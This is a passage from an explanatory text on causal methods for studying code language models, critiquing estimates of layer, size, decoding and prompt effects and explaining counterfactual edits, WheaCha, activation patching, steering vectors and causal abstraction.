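The paper does not state the unit of the layer effects. It defines the average treatment effect as the difference between T = 1 and T = 0, which in a linear regression is the effect of one more unit of T. If T is the number of layers, going from 6 to 24 layers would raise the average probability of a block token by 18 × 0.018 = 0.32. That would be a very large improvement, because block tokens had a median probability of only 0.09 in the six-layer model on the buggy-code dataset. The loss would fall by 18 × 0.0124 = 0.22, which would lower perplexity by about 20% if the loss is a mean per token.

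The team could instead have coded the three models as 0, 1 and 2. Moving from 0 to 2 would then add only 0.036 to the probability of block tokens, though this would still be a rise of about 40% on a base of 0.09.

The formula gives a rough way to choose between the two readings, because each implies a different spread of the outcome. With equal numbers of results from 6, 12 and 24 layers, sd(T) is 7.5, so block probabilities would need a standard deviation of 0.018 × 7.5 / 0.725 = 0.19. With the 0, 1, 2 coding, the standard deviation would need to be 0.02. For the GRUs, where one step is one layer under either reading, the implied spreads are 0.08 for block tokens and 0.13 for extra tokens. Palacio and colleagues describe the distributions of these probabilities as similar across their models, which favours the first reading. The losses are less helpful, since the GRU spread of 0.05 lies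 between the two values implied for GPT-2, 0.19 and 0.02. Computing the standard deviation from the original data would settle the question.

The evidence for confounding is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports confounding in almost all syntax categories but gives effects for only two of the ten, because the team could not fit a linear model for the rest. For GPT-2, however, the correlation between conditionals and the number of layers is 0.682. A correlation requires both variables to vary, so a regression on layers alone would have had a slope. The problem probably came from the added code metrics, which the analysis did not need.

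The number of units varies by more than a thousand, so almost any effect per unit looks like zero. The team compared GRUs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units, found a correlation of about −0.08 between the number of units and loss, and reported an effect of −0.000005 on the probability of block tokens. If that effect is per unit, it amounts to −0.008 over the whole range, which is small but not negligible next to a probability of 0.09. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so the slope across these three sizes cannot exceed about 0.0007 per unit, even if the largest network were always right and the other two always wrong.

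### One training run is one observation

The main weakness of these cases is random variation between training runs, not confounding. Two networks with the same settings usually end up with different losses, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed controls both. Palacio and colleagues report only one trained model for each setting, so the effect of the layers can't be separated from random differences between the three training runs.

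Testing the three models on more methods does not help. It gives a more precise average for those particular models, but says nothing about how another 12-layer model would have turned out. Write the average loss of model i as:

Yᵢ = a + b × layersᵢ + sᵢ

The term sᵢ is the luck of the run. If it has standard deviation σ, the standard error of b is at least:

σ / √Σ(layersᵢ − mean layers)²

Suppose σ is 0.02. For GPT-2, the sum of squares is 168, so the standard error is 0.0015 and the estimate of −0.0124 is eight standard errors from zero. For the GRUs, the sum is 2, so the standard error is 0.014, more than twice the size of the estimate of −0.0058. If each snippet were treated as an independent observation, with 10,000 methods per model and the spread of 0.05 implied above, the GRU standard error would be about 0.0004 and the effect would wrongly appear highly significant.

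The value of 0.02 is invented, and the real one is hard to estimate from these data because a straight line fitted to three models leaves only one degree of freedom. A 95% confidence interval would therefore extend almost 13 estimated standard errors each way. Repeating each setting with several seeds solves this problem. Reducing the GRU standard error to 0.002 would take about 50 runs per setting, which is feasible for small networks but not for large ones.

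The four refutation tests cannot detect this weakness because they all reuse the same three models. The layer estimates pass all four, and adding a random common cause leaves the estimates for token probabilities unchanged to six decimal places.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

Measuring the effect of using 24 layers instead of 6 also requires stating what stays the same. Each Transformer layer has roughly 12d² weights, where d is the width of the network, so quadrupling the depth quadruples the number of weights outside the part that stores the vocabulary. A researcher who wants to know whether depth itself helps can halve the width to keep that number constant. One with a fixed amount of computation might keep the width but train the deeper model on a quarter as many tokens, since each token takes about four times as much computation. Depth could help in one of these experiments and hurt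 in the other.

Palacio and colleagues used the same training data, stopping rule and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for every model. Training ended when the loss had not improved by at least 0.01 over five epochs, or passes through the data. The deeper models could therefore train for more or less time than the others, and the estimated effect of depth includes any benefit from that difference. The learning rate was 0.001. If 24 layers work best with a lower rate, the experiment measures the effect of adding layers without retuning, which is useful to know but smaller than the full benefit of depth.

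### Thirty thousand small networks

An experiment on image classifiers comes closer to the ideal. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) uses a public collection of 30,000 networks, each with three layers and 4,970 weights. Its creators drew the hyperparameters, such as the optimizer and the activation function, independently and at random for each network. Because nothing else could have influenced the settings, the analysis is effectively an experiment, although Karimi and colleagues call it an observational study.

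To find the effect of one setting, they average over all the others:

effect of hᵢ = n: mean of [Y(hᵢ = n, other settings) − Y(hᵢ = m, other settings)], over m ≠ n and over the other settings

Every network thus contributes to the estimate for every hyperparameter, which requires far fewer training runs than varying one at a time. The collection used a single random seed, so it contains no repeated runs of the same settings. This is partly offset by the thousands of networks that share one setting and differ in the rest. The architecture never varied, so the question about layers cannot be answered from these data.

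The team tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for a prediction, actually depend on the prediction. They compared how much hyperparameters affected the predictions and the maps. They then shuffled the predictions and recomputed the maps to separate the hyperparameters' influence through the prediction from the influence that bypassed it. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, two of the four methods, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. All four methods were furthest from an ideal explanation on the most accurate networks.

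That last comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the team grouped the networks by accuracy, which is a result of the hyperparameters. Suppose there are two settings, each good or bad with equal chance, and a network is accurate if at least one is good. Among accurate networks, those with a bad first setting always have a good second one, while those with a good first setting have a good second one only half the time. Comparing these networks attributes part of the second setting's effect to the first. The settings are therefore no longer independent within an accuracy group, though Karimi and colleagues do say that they compare settings that lead to similar accuracy.

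### Changing what the model learns from

Training data can also be the treatment. In the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder with and without comments. Training with comments raised the share of exact repairs by almost 5 percentage points when the test code had comments, and lowered it by about half a point when the test code had none. The half-point drop could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

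The same design could test the claim in the do_code paper's introduction that clones in the training data affect the loss. This would require training one group of models with the clones and another on an equal amount of data without them.

Retraining is too expensive for asking about individual snippets. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, found a way to do it with a single training run. They treat memorisation as the causal effect of training on a piece of text on the model's ability to predict that text. They estimate it by difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics that compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated one:

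effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Suppose a model trains on a set of code snippets between two checkpoints, and its loss on them falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Over the same period, its loss on snippets it has not yet trained on falls from 1.5 to 1.3. General improvement at code therefore accounts for 0.2 of the first drop, and training on the snippets themselves accounts for the other 0.2.

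This assumes that the two sets would have improved equally without the exposure. Random training order makes that plausible. The assumption would fail if the training data switched from Python to Java midway and the treated snippets were all Java, because the model would improve on them for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models made for research on training. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and it depended on the order of the data and on the learning rate. The trends were similar enough across sizes to predict memorisation in large models from small ones. Lesci and colleagues also point out that earlier estimates often described an architecture, whereas theirs describe one particular trained model. A programmer who wants to know whether a tool has memorised a buggy line needs an estimate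 for that particular model. Studying the effect of the number of layers requires an estimate for the architecture, because the aim is to learn about depth in general rather than in three particular GPT-2 models.

The tokenizer is another choice developers make before training, and *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) treats its influence on a model's predictions as a causal effect. The paper draws on regression discontinuity, a design for cases where a cutoff decides who receives a treatment. In byte pair encoding, the vocabulary limit is such a cutoff. With a limit of 10,000, the last string to be merged becomes a single token and the next candidate does not, although the two are almost equally common. If the model's predictions jump between strings just inside and just outside the limit, the jump can therefore be attributed to whether a string has its own token. The estimate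 applies to strings near the cutoff, so the effect could differ for a very common keyword such as `return`.

### Model size and code smells

A larger study of code models, *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024), examined code smells, which are patterns that work but make code harder to read or maintain, such as unused variables. It introduced a score for each smell, the average next-token probability over the tokens that make it up. This score is unrelated to the propensity scores used in matching. For 10 of 13 smells, the score exceeded 0.5 in both CodeLlama and Mistral. The paper left the causes to later work.

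In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025) used 500 Python examples of each of 41 code smells. They varied model size (Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), model family at about 7 billion parameters, prompt and decoding method. When they varied size, family or prompt, they scored the same human-written snippets under every condition. They conclude that prompts and architecture matter most and that size has little influence, with most of its effects close to zero.

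Their results table does not look like that. Of the 30 size effects it lists, 29 are positive and several are large for a score that runs from 0 to 1. Many of them also cannot be right. With two equal groups, sd(T) is 0.5, and a score between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The formula for the slope then gives:

difference in means = r × sd(Y) / 0.5 ≤ r (ignoring signs)

The difference between two models therefore cannot exceed the correlation. Every model scored the same snippets, so there is no confounding, and the effect should equal the raw difference.

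| Comparison | Smell | Correlation | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B or 0.5B parameters | Multiple statements on a line | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 7B or 0.5B parameters | Missing final newline | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| StarCoder2 or CodeLlama | Missing final newline | −0.22 | −0.55 |
| Detailed prompt or none | Missing final newline | −0.10 | −0.52 |
| Detailed prompt or none | Multiple statements on a line | −0.01 | 0.10 |

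All five rows break the limit, and so do 19 of the 30 size effects. This is an inference that assumes ordinary correlations and effects on the original scale. Velasco and colleagues adjusted for length and other features of the snippets, which was unnecessary here. If they did so by matching, the arbitrary pairing seen in the prompt-template studies could explain the inflated values. A separate test of theirs also suggests that the values are inflated. When CodeLlama was instructed to avoid the smell, its median score for a missing final newline fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, far short of the 0.52 in the table. The same approach lowered the score for unused imports much more, from 0.52 to 0.23.

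The correlations are safer to rely on. For model size, they range from 0.04 to 0.34, so the larger models gave smelly code a somewhat higher probability. They would not necessarily write more of it, because a larger model is usually better at predicting all human code, smelly or clean. Suppose a small model gives the smelly token a probability of 0.20 and the clean alternative 0.30, while a large model gives them 0.35 and 0.60. The smell score rises by 0.15, but the clean token's lead also grows, from 0.10 to 0.25. Scoring a cleaned-up version of each snippet as well would distinguish a bias toward smells from better prediction in general.

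Studies of the code that models write can find a different effect of size or capability. *AI-Generated Smells* (2026), an audit of single-file tasks and larger systems built by agents, reports that more capable models write more bloated code with more dependencies between its parts. More capable models also differ in their training data and may attempt more ambitious solutions, so the audit does not isolate capability as the cause.

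The comparison between model families has a similar limitation. Velasco and colleagues attribute the differences between CodeLlama, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 to architecture, but these models also had different developers, training data and tokenizers. The tokenizer alone can change the score, because splitting a name into more pieces adds pieces that are easy to predict. The study estimates the effect of switching to another model, which is useful to someone choosing between them. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training different architectures on the same data.

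### Decoding

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses them to generate code. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and beam search keeps several candidate continuations and compares them. Changing the decoding method is the easiest intervention on the generating system because it doesn't require retraining the model.

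Velasco and colleagues gave CodeLlama the first half of each snippet and had it write the rest using either greedy search or one of five other decoding methods. They used Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to find smells in the new half, then scored those smells. All five alternatives to greedy search raised the score for trailing whitespace, by 0.15 to 0.28. Their effects on the score for calling Python's special methods directly when a normal operator would do ranged from zero to −0.14. The team takes this as a sign that random sampling makes this smell less likely.

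The score cannot show that, because it exists only when the model has written the smell. Suppose a program has two places where a smell could occur. In the first, the model gives the smelly token a probability of 0.3 and a clean token 0.6. In the second, it gives the smelly token 0.7. Greedy search writes only the second smell, with a score of 0.7. Sampling writes the first smell 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, which is again one smell on average. The average score of the smells it writes is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so the score drops by 0.12 although the average number of smells is the same.

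Adjusting for the length and nesting of the code is a further problem here, because it removes part of the decoding method's effect. Velasco and colleagues justify the adjustment by noting that sampling at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, tends to produce longer and more deeply nested code. But this means that length and nesting are consequences of the decoding method. Counting the smells in every completion, including those with none, and comparing the counts for the same snippet across decoding methods would avoid both the score and the adjustment.

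## Explaining a single prediction: small edits and changes to internal activations

The effects reported so far are mostly averages over many programs. These averages may not explain why a model flagged a particular function as vulnerable, which is what the function's developer wants to know.

Suppose a researcher adds the comment "input already checked" to 100 functions and records a detector's estimated risk before and after. In 50 functions the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and in the other 50 it rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The average treatment effect is 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, although the comment reverses the detector's verdict on every function. The distribution of scores is also unchanged, with 50 functions at 0.2 and 50 at 0.8 both before and after the edit. If the researcher had instead compared one set of functions without the comment to a different set with it, the scores could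 look the same as if the comment had no effect on any function.

A researcher can observe both potential outcomes for a single function by running the model on it before and after an edit, whereas a doctor can observe only one outcome for a patient. The edit has to be one specific change, because "removing the bug" could mean any of several repairs. The model also has to stay the same between runs, which is not guaranteed with a commercial model that its provider updates.

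If the model samples its answers, each potential outcome is a success rate that the researcher has to estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 20 runs on the original prompt and 8 of 20 on the edited one. The difference is 0.2, but its standard error is about 0.15, so the edit may have had no effect. With 500 runs of each, the standard error would be about 0.03. Reading the token probabilities directly, where the model provides them, avoids this sampling noise.

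### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

In research on explanations, a counterfactual usually means a small edit to the input that changes the model's output. In Pearl's theory, a counterfactual is the outcome that a particular unit would have had under a different treatment. To compute it, one infers the unit's background factors from what happened, sets the treatment to its new value, and recomputes the outcome with those factors unchanged.

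Suppose the loss on a method follows this equation, where "long" and "buggy" are 0 or 1 and U stands for everything else, such as unusual names:

loss = 1.0 + 1.0 × long + 0.3 × buggy + U

A long, buggy method has a loss of 2.7. The equation without U gives 2.3, so U is 0.4. Setting "buggy" to 0 and keeping U at 0.4 gives 2.4, the loss this method would have had without the bug. If U averages zero, long fixed methods have a mean loss of 2.0. That is too low for this method because its names would still be unusual.

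Rerunning a model makes the first step unnecessary. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a neural network as a structural causal model in which the input serves as the background factors and determines everything else. A researcher who changes one token and leaves the rest of the code alone therefore keeps the background fixed. If the model samples, the background also includes the random numbers the software used, so finding out what a particular completion would have been requires reusing them.

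Rerunning the model on the edited code shows only how the edit changes the model's prediction. A programmer who had avoided the bug might also have written a different loop, and predicting that would require a causal model of the programmer.

Palacio and colleagues estimate averages over many snippets, so the "counterfactual" treatments in do_code fit neither meaning of the word. Counterfactual explanations in the small-edit sense do concern a single program. Rerunning the model measures each edit's effect on that program, and the explanation is an edit chosen because it flipped the output, though other edits may flip it too.

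### Searching for a small edit that flips the prediction

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for such edits built at Facebook, where BERT-like classifiers check code changes before human review. The search hides a token, uses a masked language model to generate plausible replacements, and runs the classifier on each edited version. If a replacement flips the prediction, the search records it as an explanation. Otherwise it takes the most promising set of tokens so far, adds one more and tries again. It changes every occurrence of a name together, and it favors edits that are close to each other because engineers had found scattered ones confusing.

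In the paper's running example, a developer replaces a call to the optimised function `genStoreHandle` with a call to the more general `genHandle`. A classifier predicts that the change will slow the software down. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning, so the developer can focus on that call rather than the rest of the change.

The replacements have to be plausible, since a classifier can change its answer merely because the code is strange. Replacing a function's return value with `await 5` might remove a warning but would reveal little about why the classifier gave the warning. Cito and colleagues set three conditions for an explanation: the edit changes the prediction, it changes the correct answer, and the edited code looks natural. The second condition separates explanations from adversarial examples, which change the prediction but not the correct answer.

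The search can't enforce that condition, because nobody has labelled the edited code. Cito and colleagues instead rely on the classifier being accurate, so that when its prediction changes, the correct label has usually changed too. This assumption is weakest for wrong predictions, and they make use of this by treating a nonsensical explanation as a hint that the prediction is wrong.

Three Facebook engineers and research scientists tried the explanations on 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful, nine of them very useful, and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases (87%). Nobody judged predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped. If 24 of the 30 predictions were right, someone who always trusted the classifier would have scored 80%. Some of the explanations that users disliked contained calls to methods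 that did not exist.

The researchers also compared explanations with reasons that experts had written for a classifier of taint propagation (the spread of untrusted data through a program). In 10 of 11 cases, at least one of the top five explanations shared half or more of its tokens with the expert's reason. But they had started with 30 code changes and dropped those for which they found no explanation of five tokens or fewer, so the search produced a matching explanation for 10 of the 30.

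That filter also affects the comparison with SEDC, an older method that deletes tokens until the prediction flips. The replacement search won or tied in 10 of the 11 cases, and SEDC won or tied in two. SEDC found no explanation in four cases, whereas the replacement search found one in every case because the filter required it. A fair comparison would include changes on which only SEDC succeeded, if there were any.

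The search often finds many explanations for one prediction. For one change of 301 tokens, it found 124, each replacing two or three tokens. Users saw at most five, the ones that lowered the classifier's score the most. Each edit is enough to flip the prediction, but isn't necessarily the only reason for it.

A flip also does not show whether the old token or the new one caused the change. If replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning but nine other plausible replacements do not, the classifier may be responding to `genSimple` because it associates that name with fast code. Reporting how many replacements flip the prediction would help distinguish these cases.

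### The code that a prediction depends on

Deleting code avoids this problem because it adds no new token. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) used their method, SIVAND, to shrink programs while keeping the model's prediction the same. They found that models often relied on just a few syntactic features. The remaining code is sufficient for the prediction, but the model may not have needed it in the full program.

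Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *WheaCha*, give the example of a Java method that adds an item to a list. The network seq-GNN correctly predicts the method's name, `addItem`. It makes the same prediction from the statement `log("Add item;")` alone. Yet deleting that statement from the full method barely changes the probabilities, so it can't be the main reason for the original prediction.

WheaCha therefore looks for the smallest set of tokens that is both sufficient and necessary. The model must make the same prediction from these tokens alone, and a different one when they are missing from the program. Wang and colleagues call these tokens the "wheat" and the rest of the program the "chaff". In the example, the wheat is `mItems.add()`. WheaCha tries single statements, then pairs, then larger combinations, until one meets both conditions. It then removes parts of that combination, or replaces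 names with words the model has never seen, as long as both conditions hold.

The method was applied to code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT. The wheat averaged between 6 and 10 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. In about half to three-quarters of programs, it consisted only of names. For one method that sorts an array, the wheat was the single variable name `swapped`.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether methods that rank tokens by importance would find the same wheat. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each token as the input goes from blank to its real value. SHAP scores a token by how the prediction changes when it is added to different sets of other tokens. Attention weights describe how strongly the network draws on each token. The table shows how often the highest-ranked tokens included all of the wheat for code2vec.

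| Share of tokens included | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 52.5% |
| Top 50% | 13.9% | 6.4% | 62.5% |
| Top 90% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 69.2% |

The measure is strict, since a method that ranks eight of nine wheat tokens first and the ninth last gets no credit. Even so, a random ranking would place all of a nine-token wheat in the top 90% about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Integrated Gradients does worse, so it must often give very low scores to tokens that are essential under WheaCha's definition. Its ranking may still be right, because the comparison takes that definition as the truth, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods define importance differently.

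A 2023 version of the study adds SIVAND and Facebook's replacement search to the comparison and reports that neither captures the wheat precisely. This is unsurprising for the replacement search, which never requires the tokens it picks out to produce the prediction by themselves. The study also reports that users were much better at identifying faulty models with WheaCha than with the other methods.

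WheaCha's fragments don't resemble the complete methods in the training data, so the model's answers to them could be arbitrary. To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 458 students and 84 developers to check labels for fragments, added the fragments to the training data, and retrained the models. The wheat was identical before and after retraining for 92.5% to 97.3% of programs, while SIVAND's explanations stayed the same for only 38% to 46%. This stability is good evidence that WheaCha's results are not caused by the unusual input, although the retrained models are not quite the same as the original models to be explained.

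### Copying activations from one run into another

A flipped prediction shows that the output depends on a word, but not how the word affects it. Researchers have often looked for an answer in a network's attention weights. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier studies of code models had ignored weights below 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of them. The attention heads (parts of a layer) that seemed to capture syntax best under this cutoff often just attended to the next token. Even with a better cutoff, attention weights would show only an association, because a model can represent a relation between two tokens without using it in its prediction.

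To show that a network uses the information in an activation, researchers have to intervene on it. An activation is a list of numbers that the network calculates at one layer for one token. In the causal graph that McGrath and colleagues describe, activations are variables, and the network's arithmetic supplies the equations. The direction of each arrow is therefore known, whereas researchers have to guess it for code length and bugs. A researcher can set an activation to new values and let the later layers recompute.

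In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which city to name. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

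*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) applied this to code. In one example, a function tests whether a number is even by returning `n % 2 == 0`, and the model has to predict the output for the input 4. The correct output is `True`. The researcher then changes "even" to "odd" in the function's description but doesn't change the code. The correct output is still `True`, but the description now suggests `False`.

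Let m be the model's score for `False` minus its score for `True`, before it converts scores into probabilities. Suppose m is −3 with "even" and +1 with "odd". Counting only these two answers, the probability of `False` rises from about 5% to 73%. Now the researcher runs the "even" prompt again, but copies in the activation for the token `0` at layer 11 from the "odd" run, and m becomes −1. The recovery score is the share of the original gap that the copied activation reproduces:

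recovery = (m patched − m even) / (m odd − m even) = (−1 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.5

The token `0` is the same in both prompts. If copying its activation moves the answer halfway, information about the word "odd" must have reached that token by layer 11.

### What patching shows about misleading names and comments

Abdelsalam and colleagues built 45 sets of three Python snippets. In the first snippet, the names and comments agree with the code. To create a mismatch, they changed a name or comment in the second snippet and the code in the third. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far larger than CodeBERT, and always took the most probable token, so differences between outputs could not come from random sampling.

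| Correct output predictions | Names and code agree | Name or comment changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Disagreement lowered accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers followed the misleading name or comment. But the researchers kept a pair of snippets only if at least one of the four models answered the matching version correctly and was misled by the conflicting one. Even if the other three models were unaffected, this rule would produce an average drop of 25 points. The effect on unselected snippets is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table. The selection biases the patching results less, because they concern where the information travels once a conflict exists.

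In those results, recovery peaked first around layer 2 at the changed words, then around layers 10 to 11 at intermediate tokens, and finally around layers 23 to 26 at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Most runs had only one or a few such intermediate tokens. In the even-number example with Qwen2.5, the `0` in the condition was one of them.

The results at the two ends of this progression follow largely from how patching works. If two prompts differ in a single word, copying that word's activation before the first layer is the same as changing the word, so recovery must be 1. Copying the last token's activation after the final layer copies the answer itself, so recovery must again be 1. The observed medians were 1.01 and 1.00. The middle is more informative because the method does not require the information to pass through so few tokens. The median recovery at those tokens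 was 0.52, but this is somewhat inflated because it includes only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

When the same models wrote unit tests, the information also appeared in the part of the test they wrote before the expected value. The share of correct assertions fell by 18.5 to 43.9 points when the description and the code conflicted. Some passing tests used inputs for which the two agree, so they would not alert a developer to the conflict.

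Abdelsalam and colleagues also describe newer work on whether code models represent whether code is correct. Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, to find directions associated with correct code. CodeCircuit (2026) traces the flow of information during generation to identify the lines that contribute to predictions of correctness.

### Steering a model back to the right type

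Patching copies an activation from one run. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) instead averaged activations over many runs and used the result to correct new predictions. The code model StarCoderBase, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters, had to fill in a missing type annotation in Python or TypeScript, such as `str` for a variable that holds text.

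They started with programs for which the model predicted the right type, and edited them until it got the type wrong. The edits renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a made-up type. Because the right answer stays the same, these edits are adversarial examples rather than explanations by the definition of Cito and colleagues. The edits are also not especially small, with a mean edit distance of 74 for Python and 327 for TypeScript.

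For each kind of edit, Lucchetti and Guha averaged the difference between the activations before and after the edits. They added this average, called a steering vector, to the activations for new programs for which the model had predicted the wrong type. As a control, they added a random vector. The table shows how often the 1-billion-parameter model then predicted the right type.

| Edit | Python: steering | Python: random | TypeScript: steering | TypeScript: random |
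|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 75% | 11% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 41% | 31% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 29% | 26% |
| All edits | 36% | 16% | 51% | 11% |

The random-noise control matters because accuracy before steering was zero by construction, so any disturbance could only leave it at zero or raise it. For renamed variables in TypeScript, steering was only 3 points better than random noise in this model, though the gap was 17 points in the larger one. For renamed types, steering clearly had an effect beyond that of noise.

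A vector computed from TypeScript programs worked almost as well on renamed types in Python, correcting 85% of them. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a general mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits kept it from recognising the task. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the vector cancels the artificial names' effect on the activations, which could be similar in both languages. Using a vector computed from one kind of edit to correct errors caused by another would help distinguish the two explanations.

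### Backup components and competing accounts

When researchers remove a component to test whether a network needs it, other components may compensate. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a general language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from unrelated prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Some other layers that normally suppress the most probable answer also suppressed it less.

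Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token. When a researcher removes that layer, a later layer adds 1.2 more than usual, so the score falls by only 0.8. The first layer's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.8. If the later layer compensated fully, the total effect would be zero, and the researcher might conclude that the first layer did nothing.

McGrath and colleagues did not test a code model, but Lucchetti and Guha were concerned that a patch to theirs might work simply by disturbing the network and setting off a backup mechanism. They included the random vector for this reason. Its success rates reached 31%, so disturbance alone could account for some of the repairs.

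Parts of a prompt can compensate for each other in the same way, and a factorial experiment reveals this by removing them in combination. Inside a network, testing all pairs of activations soon becomes impractical. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studies such interactions between components.

Even when an intervention has a clear effect, researchers have to describe what the activation represents. Causal abstraction is a formal test for such descriptions. The researcher writes a simple program that might explain the network, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes the same change to both. The description passes if the program and the network always give the same output.

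Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show that the result can depend on how the researcher divides up the activations. Their example is a tiny network that computes `p and q`, where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. One hypothesis is that h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q. With p = 0 and q = 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Copying h₁ from a run in which both inputs are 1 sets it to 0.60. If the hypothesis were correct, the network would now output "true". The sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis is wrong.

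The hidden units contain p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates them back before copying, the description passes every test. The network is the same in both cases, so the first failure showed only that p and q were not stored in separate units.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a description is correct either. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. A description with one variable for the relation between the words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", passed every test. But that variable turned out to consist of two separate representations, one for each word. Similarly, an activation in a code model that seems to mean "this loop runs one step too far" might contain only the comparison operator and the loop's limit, which the model uses later to make that judgement.

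### What the inside of a network can and cannot add

Interventions on activations can distinguish models that behave identically. For example, two code models might both give the wrong output whenever a comment is misleading. One never computes what the code does once it has processed the comment, while the other computes the right answer in its middle layers but the comment overrides it near the end. A causal graph of inputs and outputs can't distinguish them, because every edit has the same effect on both. Patching the middle layers could. The difference matters for fixing them, because the second model already has the right answer available.

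Patching can't measure how much a company's coding tool would improve if developers deleted their outdated comments. That improvement depends on how common such comments are in the company's code and what they contain, so estimating it requires averaging the effect over that code. Patching also combines activations from two different runs, which can put the network in a state that no program would produce. The resulting change in output may not match the effect of any edit a developer could make.

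The methods also differ in their practical requirements. Abdelsalam and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, and pairs of snippets that every model split into the same number of tokens. They note that such pairs are often not possible with larger files and whole repositories. The replacement search at Facebook needed only the classifier's label and score for each edited version, but took from 30 seconds for a small code change to 10 minutes for a very large one. Estimating the average effect of a prompt or an edit requires only the model's answers.
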